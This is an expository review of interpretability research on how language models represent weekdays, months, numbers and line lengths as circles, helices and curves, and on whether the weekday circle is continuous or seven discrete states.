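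The paper's example of a separable feature is latitude and longitude. Every place has both, but if they are independent, so that neither helps predict the other, they count as two features that happen to occur together. They can only be roughly independent in real text, since the places people write about are not spread evenly over the map. The paper's example of a mixture is dog breed, with a separate axis for each breed. If a beagle is (1, 0) and a poodle is (0, 1), the second coordinate is zero for every beagle, and the feature splits into a beagle feature and a poodle feature that are never active together.

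A full circle is irreducible. On a circle of radius 1, a point at height 0.6 must have a horizontal coordinate of 0.8 or −0.8, so the coordinates depend on each other, and rotating the circle does not make them independent. A straight line meets the circle in at most two points, so no line contains a noticeable share of it.

Seven separate points, one for each day of the week, are harder to classify. If the activations for each day all fell on exactly the same point, the feature would be a mixture, because a line through Monday and Tuesday would contain two sevenths of the distribution. Real activations scatter around those points, so almost nothing meets either condition exactly. Because the strict definition can't classify real clusters, Engels and colleagues replaced it with two scores.

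### The separability and mixture indices

The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing a tells us about b on average. It is zero if the two are independent. The minimum is over all rotations, so a high score means that no choice of axes makes the coordinates close to independent. For a two-dimensional cloud, Engels and colleagues tried 1,000 angles and estimated the mutual information at each by sorting the points into a 40-by-40 grid.

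The mixture index is

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

The vector v and the constant c define a line in the plane. The formula gives the share of points whose distance from this line is less than ε times the points' typical (root-mean-square) distance from it. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and searched for the line that gives the largest share. A large share suggests that part of the cloud of points is one-dimensional.

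They tried both scores on artificial clouds before they scored the clusters from GPT-2:

| Cloud of points | Separability index (bits) | Mixture index |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, likely a mixture | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Artificial, separable | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Artificial, irreducible | 2.68 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 weekdays, components 2 and 3 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

The weekday cloud has a higher separability index and a lower mixture index than typical GPT-2 clusters, and both differences are evidence of irreducibility. But it is still far from the ideal case, because almost half its points fit in one narrow band, compared with about 22% for an evenly filled circle and 29% for seven equally common exact points. One likely reason is that weak activations sit near the center of the circle, where a single band can contain points from several days.

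Engels and colleagues averaged the scores S and M over several pairs of principal components, then ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by S(1 − M). The days ranked ninth, the years fifteenth and the months twenty-eighth. A different way of combining the scores moved the months down to 105th. The team had already picked out the three circles by eye, and the ranking is a fairly good check on that choice. The scores alone would not have singled out the circles, because several clusters with no obvious interpretation scored as high or higher.

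Both scores measure how the activations are distributed, not how later layers use them. Engels and colleagues considered a definition based on steering, in which a feature is reducible if the model's answers stay the same when its parts act separately. They decided against it because it requires choosing a task first, so it cannot guide an open-ended search. They ran separate experiments to test whether the models use the circles.

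### Superposition with larger features

In the original superposition hypothesis, each term in the sum that makes up an activation is a single number fᵢ multiplied by a vector vᵢ, and the vectors are nearly perpendicular. Engels and colleagues proposed a multi-dimensional version:

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Here each fᵢ is an irreducible feature, which can consist of several numbers, and Vᵢ is a matrix with one column for each number. For an ideal weekday circle, f would be the cosine and sine of the day's angle, and the two columns of V would span the circle's plane. Every direction in one feature's subspace must be nearly perpendicular to every direction in another's.

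Seven evenly spaced days in a plane fit the original hypothesis as two features, one for the cosine and one for the sine, but not as seven, because neighboring days are 51° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.62. One can always break a multi-dimensional feature into one-dimensional pieces, which is why Engels and colleagues call their hypothesis a stricter version of the original. The disagreement is over whether pieces that depend on each other this closely should count as separate features.

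The weekday circle is evidence about relations among features, and so about whether those relations are more basic than the features, only if Monday and Tuesday are features in their own right. In the multi-dimensional version, the order of the days is the internal shape of one feature, and the only relation between different features is that they are nearly perpendicular. The circle is then evidence that features can have more than one dimension.

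Features with more dimensions take up more space. Engels and colleagues proved that a space can still hold exponentially many of them as its own dimension grows, but in their construction the exponent shrinks with the square of the largest feature's dimension. If this estimate is close to the true limit, there is strong pressure on a network to use as few dimensions per feature as possible.

Some researchers still defend the view that features are one-dimensional. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that activations are sparse sums of single directions, which they call atoms, and prove that larger autoencoders should keep the most common atoms that smaller ones find. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features recovered by autoencoders with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in all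 five larger sizes, up to 131,072 entries. This is good evidence that many features behave like stable single directions, but they did not test days or months. The theory also requires that no small set of atoms can cancel out. Any three vectors in a plane have some combination that adds up to zero, so if the seven weekday directions form a circle in one plane, they cannot all be atoms.

### Looking for shapes by eye

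Very few clusters were circles. For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues plotted the 500 clusters whose entries were most alike and found three circles. One of the researchers later listed a dozen clusters that might have interesting structure, including numbers ordered by value, amounts of money, and opposites such as "up" and "down". For Mistral, they inspected about 2,000 clusters, and only those for days and months were clearly interesting. They could not say why there were so few. Perhaps few multi-dimensional features exist, or the clustering missed them, or most have more than two dimensions, or the researchers failed to recognize other shapes.

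The Apollo Research essay suggests that the discovery of circles may reflect a streetlight effect, in which people find things where it is easiest to look. A circle fits in a plane and is easy to spot on a plot. Researchers were also primed to look for circles because Nanda and colleagues had shown in 2023 that a small network trained on modular addition (adding hours on a clock, for example) represents the numbers on circles. The essay concludes that meaningful arrangements are probably everywhere. The bias is real, but it only makes the count of circles a poor guide to how common other arrangements are, since planar plots would miss complicated shapes however many there were. A commenter on the essay added that circles are less of a coincidence than they seem, because they are essentially the only nontrivial way to represent addition that wraps around.

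Plotting a shape in a plane can also hide part of it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) includes a plot of the months in three components, in which the circle also rises and falls along the third. Olah, in the Anthropic update, warns against dismissing such ripples as noise, because the extra dimensions may keep neighboring points far enough apart for the model to distinguish them.

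### The dispute over "linear"

The paper first appeared as *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024). Other researchers objected to the title because a circle, though curved, lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. A model can add the weekday feature to other features in the ordinary way, and a linear probe can find the plane. Engels and colleagues agreed, explaining that by "non-linear" they had meant only that the subspace has more than one dimension. The published title became *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The discussion also prompted Olah to separate the claim that features add and scale from the claim that they are one-dimensional, and the circles are evidence against only the second.

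Olah points out that if a more intense feature is a longer vector, each point on the circle must lie on a ray from zero, and a change in meaning must be a change in angle. The cone in GPT-2 roughly fits, since the angle gives the day and the distance from the center gives the intensity.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* distinguishes another sense of "linear", in which a feature is linearly accessible if a linear function can read its strength. When the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, a single day does poorly by this standard. Along Tuesday's direction, Tuesday at strength 1 gives a reading of 1, but Monday at strength 2 gives 1.25. Anyone who reads only that direction will mistake a strong Monday for a Tuesday. Comparing the readings along all seven days' directions correctly identifies Monday, because its own reading is 2, the largest of the seven.

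One can still describe the circle as a set of single directions. Each ray has a fixed meaning, so Olah compares a multi-dimensional feature to an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features. But no ray is privileged, and every angle would have one, including the angles between days. He suggests that the circle is more naturally a single feature if those in-between angles also have meaning, for example if the model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday.

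## Whether models use the weekday circle, and whether it is continuous

To test whether models use the weekday circle, Engels and colleagues moved a model's activations to a different point on the circle during a run and checked whether the answer changed to match. They used Mistral 7B and Meta's similarly sized Llama 3 8B.

### Writing a new day onto the circle

For this test, Engels and colleagues used prompts whose answers depend on the day or month. The prompts end with phrases such as "Two days from Monday is" or "Four months from January is". Seven days and seven intervals gave 49 weekday prompts, and twelve months and twelve intervals gave 144 month prompts.

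| Model | Weekday prompts correct (of 49) | Month prompts correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 small | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 small has the circles but cannot do the task.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a separate activation for every token. Engels and colleagues intervened at the token for the starting day. They took the first five principal components of the activations there, z, and fitted a linear map P from these to a circle of radius 1. The fit minimizes the sum, over all prompts, of

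‖Pz − (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))‖²

where α numbers the days from 0 to 6. To replace Monday with Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on this circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the prompts. The activation at that token then contained Thursday's angle and nothing else specific to the prompt. If the model now answers "Saturday" instead of "Wednesday", later layers must have taken the starting day from the circle.

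They measured how the model's score for the original answer changed relative to its score for the new one. For comparison, they also tried copying the whole activation from a run with the new day, copying only its five principal components, and inserting the average activation. In the early layers, writing a point on the circle worked almost as well as copying the whole activation. It usually worked better than copying the five components, but that comparison is not quite even, because copying only the components leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and the rest could still contain the original day. The effect disappeared after layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

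The circle from the autoencoder search also worked, which is a useful check because the autoencoder was trained on general text and not on these prompts. At layer 8 of Mistral, writing days onto this circle brought the average score difference (original answer minus new answer) to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the circle fitted to the prompts. When the layer 8 circles were applied at layer 6, the autoencoder's circle still gave −2.32, while the fitted one gave 0.03 and so no longer worked.

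Finally, they tried a grid of points inside and outside the circle at layer 5 of Mistral, using 100 angles and going out to twice the circle's radius. The model's top answer depended on the angle, as expected if the angle represents the day.

These experiments are good evidence that later layers read the starting day from the plane of the circle, but they don't show whether the order of the days around the circle matters to the calculation. The model could add two days by rotating the starting day two sevenths of a turn, much as small networks trained only on modular addition rotate numbers. It could also treat the seven points as labels, in which case any seven well-separated points would work.

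### Six plus August is fourteen

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B, adds numbers instead of rotating along the circle. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

They located the addition with distributed alignment search, which looks for a small subspace of the activations where copying the contents from one run to another changes the answer as if a single variable had changed. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer "December". At the last token of the prompt, just before the block of neurons in layer 18, copying the starting month or the interval had the intended effect more than 95% of the time. Just after that block, copying the starting month worked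 about 80 percentage points less often, while copying the answer now worked nearly every time. The neurons in layer 18 therefore combine the starting month and the interval.

Feucht and colleagues found a circle of months at the token for the starting month throughout the model's layers. At the last token, where the addition happens, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. They searched only the first five principal components, so they could have missed a fainter circle. Their stronger evidence comes from copying activations between different tasks.

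Copying the relevant subspace from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model complete the sum with 14, or sometimes with 114. A circle of twelve months could not produce this result, because 14 and 2 have the same angle on it. Months prompts with sums of 9 and 21 also gave different numbers, although both mean September. Across all months prompts, the model gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, over 60% of the time, and it never named a month. Copying in the other direction, from 6 + 8 into a months prompt, made the model answer "February". For months, these transfers succeeded about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without any intervention.

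The addition itself uses circles, but they are circles for numbers. On a circle with period T, the number n has the angle 360° × n/T, and Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Four of these are compared here with a circle of twelve months:

| Period | Angle of 2 | Angle of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 288° |
| 10 | 72° | 144° |
| 20 | 36° | 252° |
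| 12 (months) | 60° | 60° |

The long periods separate distant numbers, and the short ones separate neighbors. For instance, 14 and 15 are less than 4° apart on the circle with period 100 but opposite each other on the circle with period 2.

A group of 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, does most of this computation. Each neuron responds periodically to the sum and adds a vector to the circle with the same period. On each circle, the vectors from the active neurons add up to a vector pointing at the angle of the sum. Switching off the 28 neurons cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer only cut it to 86%. Switching off just the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the correct month to the months next to it.

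The model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues fitted the number circles on ordinary sums, then used them to steer the model on these three tasks, and its answers changed as predicted. But they had to amplify the intervention tenfold, so later layers probably use other information too.

The model's mistakes fit this account. It answered every months prompt correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 68% of them when the sum was between 13 and 24, and 31% when it was larger. If the model rotated, four months after November would be no harder than four months after January. In many of the failures, the model had the right sum but converted it to the wrong month. For questions it answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, copying its activations into an ordinary addition prompt still gave the correct total 63% of the time.

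The study covers one model and only forward addition, and it does not explain how 14 becomes February. Its results are compatible with the earlier interventions, which changed the starting day before the model copied it to the last token. The circle can supply the starting day or month even though the addition happens elsewhere and in a different form. *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), from Goodfire, the interpretability company whose researchers worked on this study, calls geometric structures the data structures of neural networks. A data structure matters because of the operations that use it. These experiments establish only one operation for the weekday or month circle, looking up the day or month, and this would work even if neighbors on the circle were not neighbors in the calendar. The number circles better support the causal claim about relations, because the neurons add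 up vectors on them.

### The case for a continuous circle

The order of the days would matter more if the points between them also had meanings, as in Olah's example of midnight on Tuesday. Engels and colleagues saw clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between adjacent days. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the activations at layer 30. The early versions lay closer to the previous day, and the late versions closer to the next one. "Morning" and "evening" had the same effect. Their Mistral autoencoder also placed "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. They did not steer the model in these tests, so the results could not establish that it uses the positions in between.

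Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, did steer through them. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded activations at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They then did the same with the model's outputs, treating each output as a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The distance between two outputs p and q was

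d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs that do not overlap.

The outputs also formed a loop in calendar order, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and most of the remainder to the days next to it. Distances along the activation curve matched distances along the output curve closely:

| | Along the activation curve | Straight through activation space |
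|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | r = 0.99 | r = 0.89 |
| Months | r = 0.89 | r = 0.53 |

Here r is the correlation with distance along the output curve. To get more pairs of points, Wurgaft and colleagues added points between the averages, but they took these from the two fitted curves, not from the model. The correlations are therefore evidence about the order and spacing of the days, but provide little evidence about what lies between them.

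Steering tests the points between days more directly. For every pair of days, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one day's average to the other's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and words other than weekdays sometimes became more likely than any single day.

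They also measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve along each path. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 when steering along the curve and 0.93 when steering straight. For months, the totals were 0.36 and 1.09. Part of the difference may arise because steering along the curve changed only 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while straight steering replaced the whole activation.

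The reverse experiment gave a similar result. The researchers chose a path along the output curve, then used an optimizer to search for activations that would produce that path, starting from a straight line. The resulting activation path bent towards the activation curve. For weekdays, it scored 0.77 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match with the curve, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

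Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the curve is a core part of the model's representation. Their experiments do show that steering along the curve works better than steering along a straight line, at least near the output. This does not establish whether the model's activations ever lie between the days without steering.

### Seven spokes

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested that question and concluded that the circle consists of seven discrete states. Their main prompts were 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each repeated with all seven days. They used the same kind of fitted curve but steered much earlier, moving the activation at the weekday token around the curve at layer 2 and measuring the effect at the end of the sentence.

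In Llama 3.1 8B, when the layer 2 activation moved along the curve in equal steps, the output and the layer 28 activation barely changed near a weekday but changed quickly between weekdays. These transitions became more abrupt with each layer between 2 and 28.

To find out whether this depended on moving along the curve, Gupta and colleagues calculated the sensitivity at each point of a grid covering the circle's interior and some of the area outside. Sensitivity here means how much a tiny change at layer 2 is amplified by layer 28. It was lowest at the seven weekdays, and each low region extended inwards and outwards along a spoke. The contrast between the points in the middle of the arcs and the weekdays was as follows:

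| Model | Changes along the circle | Changes in all directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 times as sensitive | 1.12 times |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 times | 1.30 times |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 times | 1.01 times |

In Llama and Mistral, the contrast is large for movements along the circle but small when averaged over all directions. In GPT-2 XL, there is almost no contrast except along the circle.

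Earlier studies had found that activations from ordinary text tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity, with sharp boundaries between them. If this pattern is reliable, the seven low-sensitivity regions mark states the model is normally in, and its activations seldom fall on the arcs between them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how reliable the pattern is.

The steps might also have a simpler cause. "Monday" and "Tuesday" are separate words with no word between them, so the model's scores for those words could create steps in the output even if the representation were smooth. As a control, Gupta and colleagues removed all 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output before calculating the probabilities. The effect became much smaller, but its seven peaks remained. They also found the pattern in random sets of tokens. The tokens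 that followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not weekday names, and their output vectors were no more similar to the weekdays' vectors than those of random tokens were. The weekday names therefore explain much of the effect's size, but not why there are seven steps.

### Looking for something between the days

Low sensitivity is indirect evidence. Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would place an activation between two days, beginning with the time of day. They gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", with 22 clock times, and recorded the activation at the weekday token. As Engels and colleagues had reported, early times shifted the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next. But the largest shift was 6.3°, while adjacent days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar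 size. The model represented clock time mainly along another direction, at 88° to the plane of the weekdays.

They then tested whether the small shifts affect what the model predicts about time. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they steered the weekday halfway towards its neighbor. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Steering by the same distance along the part of the early–late difference that lies off the circle moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so the model's hour prediction can respond to a change of that size. This is strong evidence that the position between two weekdays does not represent the time of day in this model.

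The points between days might instead represent doubt about which day is meant, since steering halfway between two days in a late layer divides the output between them. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days. As the preference weakened, the activations moved towards the center of the circle along one day's spoke. At an even split, they were 21 to 27% closer to the center than when the sentence named one day as certain, but their angle from the nearest spoke was no larger. When the sentence favored the other day, between 76 and 95% of the activations were on that day's spoke. Five other ways of expressing the preference, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern.

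Averages can be misleading in this test. If half the activations lie on Monday's spoke and half on Thursday's, their mean lies between the two, where there may be no activations. Gupta and colleagues therefore analyzed the groups separately. This worked for weekdays two or three days apart, but the groups for adjacent days were too close to separate cleanly. As a result, the test is weakest for the arcs that matter most, such as the one between Monday and Tuesday.

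Wurgaft and colleagues had also found that uncertainty varies across the circle. They grouped weekday questions for a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, by the size of the number to be added, since larger numbers make the model less certain. Each group formed its own circle, and together the circles made a shape like a curved cylinder. Steering around each of the first three circles still moved through the days in order, but the probability was more spread out on each successive circle.

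Prompts written for an experiment can miss things that occur in real text, so Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each ending in a weekday. They used about a third to find the plane of the circle and plotted the activations for the rest in that plane. The points at first seemed to fill the spaces between the days. Activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, and neighboring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart.

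The spread could mean that context moves a day around the circle, or that it moves all seven days together. To find out which, they replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. The spread fell to 0.23, and the points separated into seven clusters. Context had mostly shifted the whole arrangement without rotating it.

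All the excerpts ended in the name of a day, so this test could not detect other words that belong between two days, such as "weekend", which Mistral places between Saturday and Sunday. But one extra word would just make an eighth state, and a continuum would need meaningful positions all along the arc.

### Why one path is smooth and the other is stepped

Wurgaft et al. and Gupta et al. steered the same model around similar curves, but one group found smooth changes and the other found stepwise ones. Their experiments used different layers, tokens and prompts.

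The prompts seem to matter least. Gupta and colleagues had avoided questions about weekdays because they push the model towards naming a day, which could itself create discrete states. The model gave weekday names 74% of the probability after such questions, but only 2% at the end of Gupta and colleagues' own sentences. When they repeated the experiment with the questions, steering the weekday token at layer 2 again gave steps. The contrast in sensitivity along the circle was 3.56, close to the 3.71 with their own sentences.

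The layer and the token have to change together because the two experiments steer different circles. The circle at the weekday token represents the day in the question, while the circle at the last token represents the answer, which the model has not yet worked out in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues could steer the answers from the weekday token about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but not at all by layer 22. They could not steer the answers from the last token until layer 18, but succeeded 83% of the time by layer 31.

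At layer 28, little computation remains before the output. A point halfway between the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday gives both words intermediate scores, and moving it slightly changes those scores slightly. This would happen even if the model never produced such a point on its own. An activation changed at layer 2 still passes through most of the network, which can pull nearby points towards the same result and push points on either side of a boundary apart. Gupta and colleagues reproduced both results on the same questions. Changing the last token's activation at layer 28 gave a smooth path, while changing the weekday token's activation at layer 2 gave a stepped one.

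The two sets of measurements are therefore compatible. Late steering should produce smooth outputs whether or not the points between the days are meaningful, so smooth outputs are not evidence for a continuous circle. But early steering produced steps, and time of day and doubt were not found on the arcs. Together, these results favor seven states over a continuous circle. This conclusion applies to weekdays, which have only seven values. A model might represent a continuous variable such as color differently.

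### What remains with seven points

The cyclic order does not depend on the points between the weekdays. For every curve they fitted, Gupta and colleagues checked that the shortest closed route through the seven weekday averages visits the days in calendar order. They measured the route in the full activation space, so the order is not an effect of projecting onto a plane. The order also appears in the model's behavior, since most of the probability outside the top answer goes to neighboring days.

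The evidence does not support a continuum between the days. A point a third of the way from Monday to Tuesday lies on a fitted curve, but there is no good evidence that it represents Monday morning, Monday evening or a one-in-three chance of Tuesday. This weakens Olah's case for treating the weekday circle as a single feature.

The strict definition of Engels and colleagues classes seven exact points as a mixture. The closer the weekday clusters come to exact points, the more reasonable it is to count each day as a separate feature. The calendar order would then be a relation among seven features rather than the internal shape of one.

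## Helices and curves for numbers and counts

The weekday circle has only seven values, with little sign of anything between them. A network that does arithmetic has to distinguish far more numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three language models (GPT-J-6B, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) represent the numbers from 0 to 99 with a line and several circles at once.

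### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on whole numbers and collected the activations after the first layer. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component rose almost in a straight line. The activations also had repeating parts, with strong periods of 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100, partly because it was strong and partly because people write numbers in base ten. Their formula for the activation of the number a is

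h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), …, sin(2πa/100)]

The list in brackets has nine terms: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the four periods. C is a matrix of weights that maps these terms into activation space. With only one period, the formula describes an ordinary helix, shaped like a spring. With four, it combines a single linear term with four circles, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalized helix.

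To fit the formula, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components, found the best C by linear regression, and mapped the result back to the full activation space. They then tested whether the model uses what the formula captures. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number's token with the formula's value for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. For comparison, they inserted the real activation, its first nine principal components, a fit with the circles but no line, and a nine-term polynomial. The table gives the gain from each substitute, at its best layer, as a percentage of the gain from the real activation:

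| Task | Line and circles | Circles only | Nine components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a modulo 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition and subtraction, the helix performs better than the nine principal components, and most of its effect comes from the circles. The components perform better for division, multiplication and the equation, so the activations must contain information about numbers that the helix formula leaves out.

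The fit also worked for numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark had held out, and it had no effect when they shuffled the numbers before fitting. However, they compared the helix with only a few alternatives. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2026), Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues warn that other shapes often fit activations almost equally well, and they cite a study in which numbers lie on a logarithmic line. The helix may also fit only numbers below 100, because GPT-J's first principal component jumps at 100.

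### Adding by rotation

On the circle with period 10, each number is 36° further around than the one before. To add 7 and 6, start at 7's angle, 252°, and turn by 6's angle, 216°, to reach 468°, which is 108° after removing a full turn. This is the angle of 13, but also of 3 and 23, because numbers with the same last digit share an angle on this circle. They have different angles on the circle with period 100, where 3 is at 10.8°, 13 at 46.8° and 23 at 82.8°.

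A network that stores cosines and sines can't add the angles directly. It could use the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for the sine, where x and y are the two angles. It must then pick an answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how small networks trained on modular addition do this. They turn back from the sum by the angle of each candidate answer and give the highest score to the candidate that returns to zero. If the score on each circle is the cosine of the leftover angle, the scores for 7 + 6 are:

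| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 12 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

If the right answer is 13, it scores highest, but the next-highest scores go to 3 and 23 rather than 12 and 14. GPT-J makes this kind of mistake. When it gave a wrong number for a sum, that number was 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that the model was failing to carry, but answers that were 10 too low were no more likely to come from sums that needed a carry. They found instead that the model's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10. The scores also tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why low answers are more common.

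In their account, GPT-J adds in three stages. Attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, bring the helices for the two numbers to the last token. Blocks of neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert that helix into scores for possible next tokens. The evidence for a helix of the sum is good, since at some layers the nine-term formula reproduced the effect of the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did.

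The evidence for rotation is weaker, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They acknowledge that small networks can use circles to add numbers by another method, and that the sum's helix had less effect in Llama than in the other two models.

The neurons that Feucht and colleagues later found in Llama fill part of this gap. Each of the 28 neurons multiplies two readings of the activation. In about 17 of them, when the question is about months, days or hours, one reading depends on the starting value and the other on the interval. In one neuron, for example, the first reading is large when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is large when the interval is one more than a multiple of five. The trigonometric identity needs products of this kind. But for ordinary sums, both readings in every neuron depend on both numbers, so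 the finding doesn't directly confirm that Llama uses the identity.

One could also describe that neuron without angles, as a rule about remainders. The period of 2 requires four such rules (odd plus odd is even, and so on), the period of 5 requires 25, the period of 10 requires 100, and the period of 100 requires 10,000, one for every pair of numbers below 100. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with many separate heuristics in individual neurons. One could therefore state the computation number by number, but rotation replaces all these rules with one. A list of rules would also have to give the vector that each neuron adds, because the answer on each circle is the angle of the sum of those vectors.

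### Training a model towards better circles

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested whether the positions on the circles matter by training Llama 3.1 8B to improve them. They used questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with sums up to 96. They rewarded the model only for placing the starting month and the interval closer to evenly spaced points on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, and never trained it on the answers.

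| Training target | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.3% |
| Correct answers | 71.9% |
| Evenly spaced circles | 73.3% |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 60.5% |
| Circles with the values scrambled | 10.2% |

The scrambled circles contain the same points as the evenly spaced ones, but with the values assigned to the wrong points. This is good evidence that it matters which value is assigned to which point.

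Training the circles for the two inputs improved the model's accuracy largely by leading it to form a cleaner representation of the sum elsewhere in activation space. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved positions on the circles into the original model, its accuracy rose to just 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the gain, and these directions mainly represented the sum.

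Learning to add does not always produce circles, either. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on addition from scratch. Circles appeared when the answer took several tokens, because each token then required a sum modulo 1,000. When the answer was a single token, whether they appeared depended on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

### Counting characters in a line

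Much of the text that language models learn from has a fixed line width, as old emails and court rulings often do. To predict where a line will break, the model must work out the width from earlier lines, count the characters since the last break, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In its main example, the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

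They took prose, removed the line breaks, and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with a dictionary of ten million entries, to look for entries whose strength depends on the character count, and ten stood out. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count grows. For most counts, two entries are active, so their relative strengths can distinguish counts that fall within the same ranges.

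Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which form a smooth, twisting curve. The curve looks like a helix in the first three components. Activations rebuilt from the ten entries alone follow the curve closely, with slight kinks near each entry's vector.

To test whether the model uses the curve, they removed the six-dimensional subspace containing it from one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where a line break came next, but hardly changed elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, they then subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count. Doing this only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

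They also used what they had learned to design an input that disrupts the model's predictions. Some of the heads that count characters attend to the previous line break, but in records of code changes these heads attend to the string "@@" instead. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew their attention away from the line break and made the model worse at predicting the next one. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

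### Why the curve bends

A network has to limit the length of its activation vectors, and bending a path lets a longer one fit within that limit. Layers typically rescale activations before using them, which removes most of the advantage of a longer vector. If only the length of the path mattered, a straight line would be best, because bending a path can only bring its points closer together.

Suppose 150 counts must be represented by evenly spaced vectors no longer than 1. On a straight line from −1 to 1, neighboring counts are 0.013 apart. Around a circle of radius 1, they are 0.042 apart. In four dimensions, the counts can follow a curve that goes once around one circle of radius 0.71 while going five times around a second, perpendicular circle of the same radius. Every vector still has length 1, but neighbors are now 0.15 apart, 11 times as far as on the line.

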